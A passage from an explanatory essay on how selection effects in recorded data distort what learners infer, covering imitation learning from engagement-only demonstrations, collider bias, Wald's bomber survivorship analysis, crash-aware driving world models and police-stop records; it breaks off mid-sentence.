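# What selection effects in recorded human demonstrations teach imitation-learned agents

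## How the decision to record shapes what an imitator learns

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of a person doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, mainly because showing a task is often much easier than writing a formula that scores every possible attempt at it. Each recording, or demonstration, stores the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm uses many demonstrations to produce a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions.

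People choose when to start filming, when to take the remote control, and which files to keep, and these choices determine which situations the policy learns from. They often depend on the same judgement the policy should learn, which is when to act and when to leave things alone. If an operator films only the jobs she takes on, her recordings give many examples of how to help but none of when not to help. This gap matters for a kitchen robot, but it matters more for a system trained on combat drone footage.

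### Copying actions and drifting off course

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the demonstrations as a collection of pairs, each an observation o and the action a that the person took, and trains a model to predict the action from the observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the goal as finding the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs, which means putting as much probability as possible on what the demonstrator did. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy comes to match the action frequencies in the dataset. If the demonstrator braked in 30% of the recorded moments that look a certain way, the clone brakes 30% of the time when things look that way. The clone therefore reproduces P(a | o) in the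 recordings, which may differ from P(a | o) over the operator's whole working day.

Engineers also use behaviour cloning to train most vision-language-action (VLA) policies, the robot models that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. Lazzati and colleagues make an assumption common in the field, that the dataset consists of successful behaviour, though not always the best possible. Libero, the benchmark they use most, supplies 50 successful human demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks, all recorded after someone had decided that the task was worth doing.

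A clone is never perfect, and its errors lead to more errors because its actions affect its future inputs. One bad turn of the wheel puts the car somewhere the demonstrator never drove, where the policy has little to go on and errs again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the task's length: a clone that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, that is as many as 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

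Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the effect in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person drove laps on a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned to steer from the images. Extra laps by the person did not reduce the controller's falls, because most laps were very similar and did not show it how to recover from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner had never been in that position.

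Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds. The expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken there. These labelled states are added to the existing data, a new policy learns from all of it, and the process repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether she agrees with what the learner did and, if not, what it should have done. On the floating track, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The guarantee also improves from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u can be as large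 as T and the advantage disappears.

Later work has partly superseded the squared figure. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic objective above reduces the growth to linear, at least when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the policy uses one rule at every time step. They also found that querying the expert cannot improve on this without further assumptions. For continuous actions, which are common in robotics, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system. Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states avoid this problem. In their simulations, predicting and executing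 several actions at a time, as nearly all large robot policies now do, also avoided it.

DAgger addresses drift within a task that someone has already begun. It asks the expert only about situations the learner reaches, so if every training run starts from a job the expert accepted, she never gets the chance to identify a job she would have declined. Foster and colleagues observe that access to an expert during training can be costly or infeasible in many applications. Most practitioners therefore work from a fixed set of recordings.

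### The recording rule

The variable S is 1 if a situation enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. The recording rule is whatever determines S, such as a person pressing a button, a motion sensor or a clean-up script. Selection bias is any difference that this rule causes between the recorded cases and all cases. Price (2026) applies the idea to quantum physics in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* and stresses that selection can both create a correlation between unrelated things and hide a real one.

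What a clone ends up copying follows from Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, S=1) = P(a | o) × P(S=1 | a, o) / P(S=1 | o)

Cloning converges to the left-hand side, while P(a | o) is the operator's true policy. The remaining fraction is the distortion. It equals 1 for every action if and only if, among situations that look the same, the chance of recording does not depend on what the operator did.

Suppose the recording rule depends only on things the learner also observes. For example, the camera runs in the kitchen but not in the hall. The fraction is then 1, and the clone learns the operator's true policy for kitchens. The only loss is coverage, because the clone has to extrapolate in the hall.

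A recording rule that depends on the action is more harmful. If the camera starts only when the operator presses "engage", the probability of recording a decline, P(S=1 | decline, o), is zero, so the dataset contains no declines. The probability of engaging is then 1 for every observation in the dataset, however rarely the operator engaged.

The decision to record may also depend on something the operator knew but the recording doesn't preserve. Suppose she hears a person call out, and the call both prompts her to start recording and makes her more likely to help. Among scenes that look alike, the recorded ones will then include calls, and therefore helping, too often. The call confounds the recorded actions, so the clone learns to associate helping with the visible scene, even though the sound prompted it. Mismatches between what an operator responded to and what the recording pairs with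 her action can be mundane. In the Libero demonstrations, Lazzati and colleagues found that the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did.

Some hidden causes of recording are harmless. For example, the night shift might have no camera and encounter different scenes from the day shift. If operators on both shifts respond to any given scene in the same way, the clone still learns the right policy for each scene it has data on.

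Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that one can recover P(y | x) from the selected data if and only if the target variable Y is independent of the selection indicator S given the observed variables X. If Y is the action and X is the observation, then whether the camera ran must add no information about what the operator did once the observation is known. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, had already answered the narrower question of when one can recover the odds ratio.

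The "only if" is the stronger half of the claim. The argument for it uses two worlds that produce identical recordings. In one, the operator engages half the time, and the system keeps 90% of engagements and 10% of declines. In the other, she engages 90% of the time, and whether the system records her doesn't depend on her choice. Either way, 90% of the recordings contain an engagement. No algorithm can tell these worlds apart from the recordings alone, however many there are, so distinguishing them requires a further assumption or data other than the recordings.

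### A thousand people near a cup

A person stands near a cup on 1,000 occasions and wants it on 100 of them. A teleoperator, who controls the robot from a distance, can make it hand over the cup or do nothing. She makes it hand over the cup on 90 of the 100 occasions when the person wants it and on 10 of the other 900. The system films only the handovers.

| | Person wants the cup | Person does not | Total |
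|---|---|---|---|
| Operator engages (filmed) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Operator declines (not filmed) | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All 100 films show a person near a cup, followed by a handover. A clone trained on them hands over the cup every time someone is near it, although the operator did so in only 10% of cases. Over the same 1,000 occasions, the clone makes 900 unwanted handovers, while the operator made 10. The clone still scores perfectly on the usual check, a test on recordings held back from training, because those recordings also show only handovers.

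Selection can hide a correlation even when the camera captures what the person wanted. Suppose people who want the cup reach for it, and the camera records the reaching. The operator engages in 90% of the cases where the person reaches and in about 1% of the others, a large difference that an imitator could learn. But the films include only cases where the operator engaged, so both rates are 100% among them. The link between wanting the cup and receiving it is missing from the data, and a better camera would not restore it.

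The films also overrepresent people who want the cup. The person wanted it in 90 of the 100 films, so a model that learned to infer people's wishes from this footage would estimate a 90% chance that somebody near a cup wants it, when the true figure is 10%.

Other recording rules, with the same operator and the same 1,000 occasions, produce quite different clones:

| What the system keeps | Recordings | Engagements among them | Handover rate the clone copies |
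|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth occasion, whatever happens | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Every occasion on which the person wants the cup, and every tenth of the rest | 190 | 91 | 48% |
| Engagements only | 100 | 100 | 100% |

A voice-activated camera might produce the average counts in the middle row if people who want the cup ask for it aloud and the files have no sound. The camera's rule doesn't refer to the operator's action, but the clone still acts nearly five times too often.

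Even the 10% clone is not much use. It hands over the cup as often as the operator does, but it can't distinguish the people who want one, because its only input is "near a cup". If it hands over the cup in a random tenth of cases, 90 of its 100 handovers go to people who did not want one. If it always takes the most likely action, it never hands over anything. Meeting the recoverability condition recovers the operator's policy as a function of what the file contains, which includes her judgement only if the file contains the information she based it on.

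Outside data can rescue the voice-activated case. Bareinboim and colleagues showed that if some factor c accounts for the selection, appears in the recordings, and has a known distribution in the full population, then

P(a | o) = Σ P(a | o, c, S=1) × P(c | o), summed over the values of c.

If annotators mark which filmed people had asked for the cup, the films give an engagement rate of 90% with a request and 1 in 90 without. A separate headcount shows that 10% of people near the cup ask for it. Weighting the two rates by how often people ask gives 0.9 × 0.1 + (1/90) × 0.9 = 0.10, the operator's true rate. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) extends the approach to experiments, such as a drug trial that recruits severely ill patients with 70% probability and mildly ill ones with 30%. The formula can't recover the true rate from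 the engagement-only films, because their recorded rate is 100% with or without a request, and so is any average of the two.

### False links between unrelated cues

A recording rule can also tie together things that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose people signal to the operator by a gesture or by a spoken request. The two are independent, and each is present 20% of the time. The operator engages if either occurs, and only engagements enter the dataset. Out of 1,000 situations:

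| | Request | No request |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture | 40 | 160 |
| No gesture | 160 | 640 (never recorded) |

Over all 1,000 situations, a gesture carries no information about a request, because requests occur in 20% of situations both with a gesture (40 of 200) and without one (160 of 800). In the 360 recordings, a request is present in 20% of the cases with a gesture and 100% of those without one. A model that learns from these recordings to guess whether somebody has asked for help will infer a request whenever there is no gesture. Applied to all 800 situations without a gesture, it infers 800 requests, of which 640 never happened.

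Engagement is a collider here, meaning a variable with two or more causes. Keeping only the cases where a collider takes one value typically creates a correlation between its causes. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives a medical example. Ear infections and throat infections may be unrelated in the general population, but a patient at an ear, nose and throat clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because something else must have brought them there. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that this effect makes it a mistake to trust associations from a skewed sample, as researchers often do even when they accept that its averages are wrong.

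Trained models seem to absorb such links. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, noted that a person's gender at birth does not depend on the year, but getting a Wikipedia biography has depended on both. McMilin gave the language models BERT and RoBERTa neutral sentences with a missing pronoun, for instance that somebody was a teenager in 1953, and varied the year from 1801 to 2001, with 60 sentences for each date. The predicted pronouns shifted with the date, and the larger versions of the models were not clearly better. The result fits the collider account but does not establish it, because McMilin assumed the causal diagram.

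An analyst deals with a confounder by comparing cases in which it takes the same value, but doing this with a collider creates a false link. With engagement-only recordings, the analyst can't avoid this because every recorded case has the collider fixed at "engaged". A policy that learns the link may then show causal confusion, which means relying on a feature that is correlated with the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it.

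### What weighting can repair

Inverse-probability weighting is a standard correction for uneven coverage. It counts each recorded case as 1/p cases, where p is the probability that a case of that kind enters the dataset. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* gives an example in which people with certain characteristics have a 25% chance of selection. Each one in the dataset gets a weight of 4, which makes the weighted group as large as the real one.

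Suppose a robot meets 800 situations in a kitchen and 200 in a workshop. The camera records a random quarter of the kitchen situations and all of the workshop ones, which gives 200 recordings from each room. The operator engages in 10% of kitchen situations and 60% of workshop situations, so the 400 recordings contain 20 + 120 engagements, or 35%. Giving each kitchen recording a weight of 4 yields 80 + 120 engagements in 1,000 situations, or 20%, the true rate. A flexible policy that can distinguish the rooms would learn the 10% and 60% rates without weights. The weights matter for a policy that has to compromise between the rooms, and they direct more of the training effort towards the kitchen, where most situations occur.

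Weighting can even correct for a recording rule that depends on the action, as long as every action has a known, nonzero chance of being recorded. If the system in the cup example films all 100 engagements and a random tenth of the 900 declines, engagements make up 53% of the 190 films. Giving each filmed decline a weight of 10 returns the engagement rate to 100 in 1,000. This does not contradict Bareinboim and colleagues, who do not assume that the recording probabilities are known. Here they are known because the system's designer chose them.

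At p = 0 the method breaks down, because the weight would be 1/0 and there is no film to apply it to. Reweighting a hundred films of handovers still gives only handovers. Statisticians call the missing requirement positivity, which means that every kind of case needs some chance of selection. *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Wavelet Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* explains that without positivity, the observed sample may not determine the quantity being estimated. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* points out, for survival times, that the observed data alone cannot show whether positivity holds. Where it fails, conclusions apply only within the observed range. For the cup films, that range is the set of jobs the operator accepted, so a clone can learn from them how to hand over a cup but not whether to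 do so.

Reweighting after training does not solve the problem either. McMilin considered adjusting the predictions of trained language models and concluded that only a weight of zero, which discards the prediction, would remove the false link between gender and date.

### Censored and truncated records

Estimating p, or accounting for the missing cases in some other way, requires information about those cases. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* warns that this information is often unavailable. Censored and truncated records differ in how much of it survives. If a record is censored, somebody knows that the missing case existed and has at least some facts about it, whereas truncation leaves no trace of the case.

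*Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (2025) distinguishes censoring, where an event is detected but its value is not, from truncation, where even the number of events is unknown. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) gives an insurance adjuster as an example of censoring. Clients whose loss exceeds the policy limit report the limit, so the adjuster knows how many of them there are but not what they lost. An obesity study that admits nobody below a certain weight has truncated data. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) lists two problems under truncation, estimating how many words Shakespeare knew and how many species nobody has seen yet.

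Censoring is unusually easy to handle when an imitator is learning whether to engage or decline, because the missing action is known. Suppose a fixed camera photographs all 1,000 people near the cup, and the robot's log contains 100 handovers. The other 900 photographs are then demonstrations of declining, since each supplies the observation and the action was to do nothing. The 1,000 photographs are denominator data, a record of all the situations that could have become demonstrations. A bare count of 1,000 people is also denominator data, but combined with the 100 films it gives only the overall rate of 10% and doesn't show which people the operator passed over. Truncated records don't give even the rate, since 100 films could have come from 100 occasions or from a million.

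However, there may be no handover because the operator was busy with another robot or looking at the wrong screen, rather than because she decided against one. A log that labels every situation without a handover as a decline mixes her judgement with her inattention, and a clone will copy both unless the log also records whether she was watching.

Statistical methods for truncated data work when the analyst knows the exact cut-off and assumes a shape for the whole distribution, such as a bell curve, so that the visible part determines the rest. They don't work on engagement-only films because the choice has two possible values and the films contain only one of them, which leaves no partial curve to extend.

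## Survivorship: bombers that returned and drives that ended safely

In the cup example, the operator's choice determined which scenes reached the dataset, but the outcome can determine this too. Survivorship bias occurs when only the cases that ended well leave a record. Nobody can inspect a bomber that crashed in enemy territory, and when a test driver brakes in time, the log shows a danger that caused no harm. Robotics teams introduce the same bias when they delete failed demonstrations.

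The usual illustration of survivorship bias is a drawing of a bomber with red dots marking the bullet holes found on returning aircraft, clustered in some places and almost absent from others. In the accompanying story, American officers in 1943 wanted to armour the parts with the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because aircraft hit there had not come back. According to popular accounts such as War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald’s Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives*, returning bombers had no holes around the engines at all. Price uses the drawing to present survivorship bias as a kind of collider bias, with survival as the collider, but warns that the story may be apocryphal.

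There is some evidence that Abraham Wald and the military disagreed about where to armour bombers. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* traces the story to Wald's memoranda and two vague passages in a memoir by his wartime colleague W. Allen Wallis. A postscript adds a note in which Wallis recalled, decades after the war, that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wallis's account supports the disagreement, but nobody knows whether Wald ever drew an aircraft with dots marking the hits.

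Wald wrote eight memoranda around 1943 for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. The Center for Naval Analyses, now CNA, reprinted them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). They are mostly algebra, and by Casselman's count five of the eight deal with how likely an aircraft is to survive a hit, regardless of where it is hit, which the drawing doesn't show. Analysts later applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, according to CNA.

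### From returning aircraft to lost ones

Wald assumed that an air force knows how many aircraft it sent out and how many hits each returning one had taken. Let aᵢ be the number that returned with exactly i hits, divided by the number sent out, and let q be the chance that an aircraft survives any one hit. To find q, Wald imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, which leave a mark but do no damage. Some fraction bᵢ of the aircraft would then have come home with i marks. With real bullets, only a fraction qⁱ of that group survives, so

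aᵢ = bᵢ × qⁱ, or bᵢ = aᵢ / qⁱ

Every aircraft outside the unhit group takes at least one hit, so b₁, b₂ and the rest must add up to 1 − a₀. This gives

a₁/q + a₂/q² + … + aₙ/qⁿ = 1 − a₀

where n is the largest number of hits on any aircraft that returned. The only unknown is q, and exactly one value between 0 and 1 solves the equation.

In Wald's first example, which uses invented figures, 400 aircraft set out and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. The equation becomes

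0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

and its solution is q = 0.851. Each hit therefore has about a 15% chance of bringing an aircraft down. The 60 damaged aircraft that returned had taken 102 hits between them and survived every one, so anyone who looked only at those aircraft would conclude that hits were harmless.

| Hits | Returned | Weight, 1/qⁱ | Implied total | Implied losses |
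|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 1.00 | 320.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 32 | 1.18 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.38 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.62 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.91 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.24 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 380 | | 400.0 | 20.0 |

The table shows the hits each aircraft would have taken if the bullets had been dummies. A real aircraft might go down before taking the later hits, and Wald's figures imply that about 12 of the 20 lost aircraft went down on their first hit and 5 on their second.

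These are inverse-probability weights. An aircraft with two hits had a 72% chance of returning, so each one that returned counts as 1.38 aircraft. Wald did not know the recording probabilities in advance, but he knew that the weighted total had to equal 400, and one equation was enough to solve for his single unknown. He could do this because his missing cases were censored rather than truncated, meaning that the air force knew how many aircraft had failed to return.

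The method depends on several assumptions, including that enemy fire caused every loss. If 5 of the 20 lost aircraft had suffered engine failure before anything hit them, the same calculation would give a survival rate of 0.88 per hit. The example also leaves out chance variation, which Wald dealt with in a later memorandum. For 500 aircraft with similar proportions of hits, he found a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.91 for the survival rate, so the true chance of losing an aircraft to one hit could plausibly be from 9% to 20%.

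The assumption that earlier hits don't weaken an aircraft matters most for badly damaged ones. If the chance of surviving each hit is always 0.851, an aircraft has a 45% chance of surviving five. If each hit can make the next more dangerous, that chance could be as low as 9% with the same data. In that worst case, all 20 lost aircraft fell to their fifth hit, so only 2 of the 22 that took five hits survived. The estimate for a single hit is much less sensitive, since 0.851 is the lowest value consistent with the data if hits do weaken the aircraft.

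Wald could narrow the range by adding an assumption about how quickly damage accumulates. In another invented example, he supposed that each hit lowers the chance of surviving the next by between 10% and 20%, which put the chance of surviving five hits between about 9% and 15%.

Positivity fails for any group from which no aircraft returned, such as those hit six times if all of them were shot down. Wald argued that when the chance of surviving a hit doesn't depend on earlier hits, such aircraft must be too few to matter, because otherwise some would almost certainly have returned.

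### Where the hits landed

In one of the eight memoranda, Wald addressed the legend's question of which parts of an aircraft are most vulnerable. He proved that the holes in returning aircraft are not enough to answer it. Suppose an aircraft has two areas, and every hole in the returning aircraft is in the first. The records would look the same whether the enemy never hit the second area or every hit there brought the aircraft down.

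To tell these possibilities apart, an analyst has to know how hits would be spread over the aircraft if none of them did any damage. Wald suggested working this out from the dispersion of the enemy's guns, or firing dummy bullets at an aircraft and recording where they land. In his example he assumed that each part receives hits in proportion to its exposed area. The chance of surviving a hit on a given part is then

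(its share of the holes ÷ its share of the area) × q

This time 400 invented aircraft set out, 359 return with 202 holes between them, and q is again 0.85.

| Part | Share of area | Share of holes | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 95% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 98% |

The engines of the returning aircraft have 39 holes, fewer than their size would predict. This shortfall implies that 39% of engine hits bring an aircraft down, compared with 5% of fuselage hits. The result assumes that hits are spread evenly over the aircraft's area. If only 19% of all hits had landed on the engines, the same 39 holes would mean that an engine hit was no more dangerous than an average one. Wallis recalled that Wald had good evidence for an even spread of hits, but the memoranda don't include it.

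The last memorandum also separates the hits by type of ammunition. In its invented data, the deadliest combination is a 20-mm cannon shell in an engine, which brings down an aircraft 53% of the time, though this estimate relies on just seven holes. Wald added that such results could guide the placing of armour, but Casselman is nearly right that he said nothing about what the military should do.

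### Driving models that rarely saw a crash

A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path for the car, and generates a video predicting what would follow. A car could use the model to compare paths before choosing one, provided the videos for dangerous paths show the danger.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that the usual training data make this unlikely. Datasets such as nuScenes and OpenDV contain almost no collisions, because crashes are rare, nobody can safely stage large numbers of them, and the drivers who collect the data resolve most conflicts before they become serious. The logs include dangerous moments, but nearly all end without a crash.

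Part of this is the coverage problem from the kitchen and hall examples. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian and the log includes the braking, the safe ending correctly shows what braking does. But the log doesn't include the same scene with a driver who carried on, so a model has to extrapolate to predict what would happen then.

The Wisconsin researchers added the missing crashes from MM-AU, a dataset of real accident videos. They trained what they call a neutral world model on 7,700 routine clips from nuScenes, 6,194 crash clips from MM-AU and 1,745 calm clips from earlier in the MM-AU videos. They also changed the training objective so that errors counted more in the parts of the image containing other road users. These parts are often small, and the standard objective gives them little weight next to the road and the sky.

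The main test compared the model with Vista and GEM, two published driving world models, on 100 accident scenes that the model had not trained on. All the accidents involved the car carrying the camera. Each model received a single image from shortly before the crash and the car's actual path, but no information about how anyone else would move. People watched the generated videos and recorded whether each one showed a collision.

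| Videos that showed a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes, starting 0.5 seconds before impact (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Calm clips from MM-AU (50) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Calm clips from nuScenes (100) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The researchers sorted the crash-free videos from the half-second test into four groups. In the most common group for both Vista and GEM, the camera car departed from its intended path, for example by slowing down. In another common group, the two vehicles moved at the same speed so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze or degraded. These two groups made up nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the other two groups, the other road user either swerved or changed speed, or faded from view. When a van crossed the camera car's path, for instance, the van vanished in Vista's video and the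 camera car stopped in GEM's.

### Choosing between two paths

The researchers tested in two ways whether better crash predictions lead to better driving decisions. The first test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 1. They picked 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies produced a path scoring above 0.9 and the other a path scoring below 0.2. A world model generated a video for each path, and a fixed formula rated the video for safety, progress and comfort. Choosing the higher-rated path gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model, while always choosing the better path would have given 0.959. These averages imply that the neutral model led to the right choice in roughly 77–82% of scenes and Vista in 58–66%, compared with 50% by chance. The improvement is substantial, but it applies to scenes chosen for having one very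 good path and one very bad one.

The second test used six field trials in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. A person drove a research van at low speed while colleagues pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path. The dummy sometimes came from behind a parked vehicle, and two trials had snow on the site. The researchers selected ten images from each trial, five from before the dummy started to cross and five from while the driver was slowing for it. They then used the world models to choose between continuing and braking for each image, and counted the driver's action as correct.

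Before the crossing, Vista led to the right choice in all 30 images and the neutral model in 27. The neutral model's three errors were all decisions to brake slightly too early, in the last image before the dummy moved. During the crossing, the neutral model led to the right choice in all 30 images and Vista in only 9.

This is encouraging evidence that what the model learned from accident videos carries over to a new camera and a new place. But the 60 images come from six runs with the same van and the same kind of hazard. The model also could not have driven the van, since it takes about 23 seconds to generate each video. Because the driver always slowed down, the trials don't show what would have happened if the van had carried on, so they can test the model's choice of action but not the collision it predicted.

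### What else could explain the gap

The difference between 9% and 86% is too large for labelling errors to explain. The labellers did not see the models' names, the videos appeared in random order, and the labellers would have had to misjudge most of the scenes to produce a gap this size. They did sometimes have to use judgement to decide whether two vehicles touched in a low-resolution video. Each model also produced only one video per scene, and another attempt might have come out differently.

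It is less clear how much of the gap comes from seeing crashes in training. The neutral model had trained on thousands of other MM-AU clips, while Vista and GEM used their published weights. Unfamiliar footage alone might make a model's video freeze or its car wander off the planned path, and these failures account for most of the missed crashes. A bias toward safe outcomes, learned from drives that ended safely, could cause the same failures. The cases where other road users swerve or vanish just in time, however, do look like the result of such a bias.

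The new training objective is another difference. The researchers compared versions of their model with and without it, but tested only how closely vehicles and pedestrians in the videos followed movements specified in advance. This comparison doesn't show how often either version would predict a crash unprompted. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with the same objective on MM-AU's calm clips alone, and then add the crashes.

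The path given to the models may also have revealed the answer. It consisted of four positions, and the clips run at about six frames per second, so the earliest position came roughly 0.8 seconds after the video began. When the video began half a second before impact, all four positions came after the crash. A car that has just hit something often stops abruptly, and only the neutral model was sure to have trained on many such paths. Smoothing the recorded paths would have blurred this clue but not necessarily removed it. The clue was absent from NAVSIM and the field trials, where the neutral model still did better, so it can't explain the whole advantage.

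The most important gap in the evidence, in my view, would be easy to miss: there are no near misses.

Every scene in the main test ended in a crash, and the calm clips came from well before any danger arose. A model that generated a crash whenever another vehicle came close would do well on both. To show that a model predicts outcomes rather than reacting to danger, researchers would need scenes that look alike half a second before the outcome, some ending in a crash and some in a narrow escape.

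Accident videos are unlikely to supply the escapes, because clips are included in datasets like MM-AU when an accident happened, the reverse of the selection in the routine logs. Combining the two sources gives many crashes and many uneventful drives but probably few close calls. It also links the look of the footage to the outcome, since all the crashes come from MM-AU. The researchers checked for this with the calm MM-AU clips. The false-collision rate on those clips was 8%, far below 86%, so the model was not simply treating all MM-AU footage as dangerous. The rate is higher than on nuScenes, but it amounts to only 4 clips out of 50, too few to show whether the look of the footage had some effect.

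### Modelling the missing cases or fetching them

Wald never saw a lost aircraft, so he inferred the losses from the number sent out, the damage to the survivors and an assumption about how hits add up. This was enough to estimate a probability without knowing what a fatal hit looked like. But a video model has to learn what a crash looks like, and it can't learn that from safe drives, however they are weighted. The Wisconsin researchers therefore had to get their missing cases from somewhere else.

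However, their second source, accident videos, has no equivalent of Wald's 400 aircraft, because the videos show how crashes unfold but not how many similar situations ended safely. The proportion of crashes in the training data therefore depended on how the researchers assembled it. They repeated clips of turns five times to balance the driving manoeuvres, after which crashes made up 41% of the training examples, far more than on any real road.

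This matters most when a scene is ambiguous. Suppose that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data and generates a crash in half of its videos for a particular scene. If crashes really make up 1 in 1,000 cases rather than 41%, the odds of a crash need to shrink by a factor of

(0.41 / 0.59) ÷ (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 694

and the 50% chance becomes about 0.14%. When the evidence is overwhelming, the correction changes less: a scene that produces a crash in 99.9% of videos still has about a 59% chance of ending in one. The calculation assumes that the crash clips are typical of real crashes and the routine clips of real uneventful driving, which is doubtful for both.

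Designers may reasonably choose a model that overestimates danger, because braking early usually does less harm than hitting someone. But they should choose the size of that safety margin deliberately, which requires an estimate of the true crash rate. A fleet operator could get one by logging every risky encounter and how it ended. Wald knew how many bombers were lost but never saw the lost planes. The operator would have both the number of crashes, from its logs, and a record of the crashes themselves, from the accident videos.

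## Police stops: records of encounters officers chose to start

Wald's method worked because the air force had counted the aircraft it sent out. Police departments rarely have an equivalent count of the people their officers see. Officers usually file a report when they stop somebody but write nothing when they see somebody and walk on, so the data are truncated.

Suppose that officers see 100 people from each of two groups, in similar circumstances:

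| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People officers see | 100 | 100 |
| People they stop | 50 | 20 |
| Stops in which they use force | 10 | 5 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 25% |
| Force per encounter | 10% | 5% |

The files cover only the stops. Officers are twice as likely to use force when they see someone from group A as when they see someone from group B. But the files show more force per stop in group B, so a researcher who compares them might conclude that any bias is against group B. This comparison leaves out the officers' choice of whom to stop, where they treat the groups most differently.

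Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, worked out how this affects research on race and police use of force. They define an encounter as any time an officer sees a civilian. The effect of race is the difference it would make if the civilian were of another race but the encounter had the same place, time and civilian behavior. This definition leaves out any bias in where departments send their officers.

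### Four types of encounter

The method sorts encounters by what the officer would do with a person of either race. Statisticians call the resulting groups principal strata.

| | Officer would stop a white person | Officer would not stop a white person |
|---|---|---|
| Officer would stop a minority person | Always-stop (an assault in progress) | Racial stop (jaywalking) |
| Officer would not stop a minority person | Anti-white stop | Never-stop (nothing suspicious) |

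Nobody can tell for certain which type a particular stop belongs to, because the record doesn't show how the officer would have treated someone of the other race. But the totals can be worked out under two assumptions. Let group A be the minority and group B white. If officers make no anti-white stops, all 20 stops in group B are always-stops. If officers also meet both groups in the same circumstances, group A has 20 always-stops too, and its other 30 stops are racial stops.

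The files therefore contain 20 serious encounters in group B, and 20 serious and 30 minor ones in group A. Officers may use less force on average in group A's encounters because jaywalking gives them less reason to. The key parameter, ρ, is the share of recorded minority stops that are racial stops. Here it is 30/50, or 0.6.

### What the correction assumes

Knox and colleagues rely on four assumptions:

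| Assumption | In plain words | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Officers use force only in stops, and they report those stops | An officer shoves somebody and files nothing |
| Monotonicity | Officers never make anti-white stops | A white person looks out of place in a mostly Black area, and an officer suspects a drug purchase |
| Non-severity of racial stops | For people of the same race, force is on average at least as likely in always-stops as in racial stops | The officers who make most of the racial stops are also the most violent |
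| Ignorability | Once the analysis allows for the recorded details, officers meet both groups in comparable circumstances | Police patrol minority areas more heavily, and the data lack the location |

Ignorability is a strong assumption, but all studies that estimate discrimination from such files make it. A study that only compares force rates among stops also needs one of two further assumptions. Measuring the full effect of race on the people in the files requires assuming that officers make no racial stops. Measuring only what happens after a stop requires assuming that officers are as likely to use force in a racial stop as in one they would have made regardless of race. Knox and colleagues consider both implausible. The stop is a collider because both race and an officer's suspicion can lead to it, and that suspicion, which reports seldom record, can also lead to force.

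### The bias and the bounds

For the minority people whom officers stopped, the effect of race on force is

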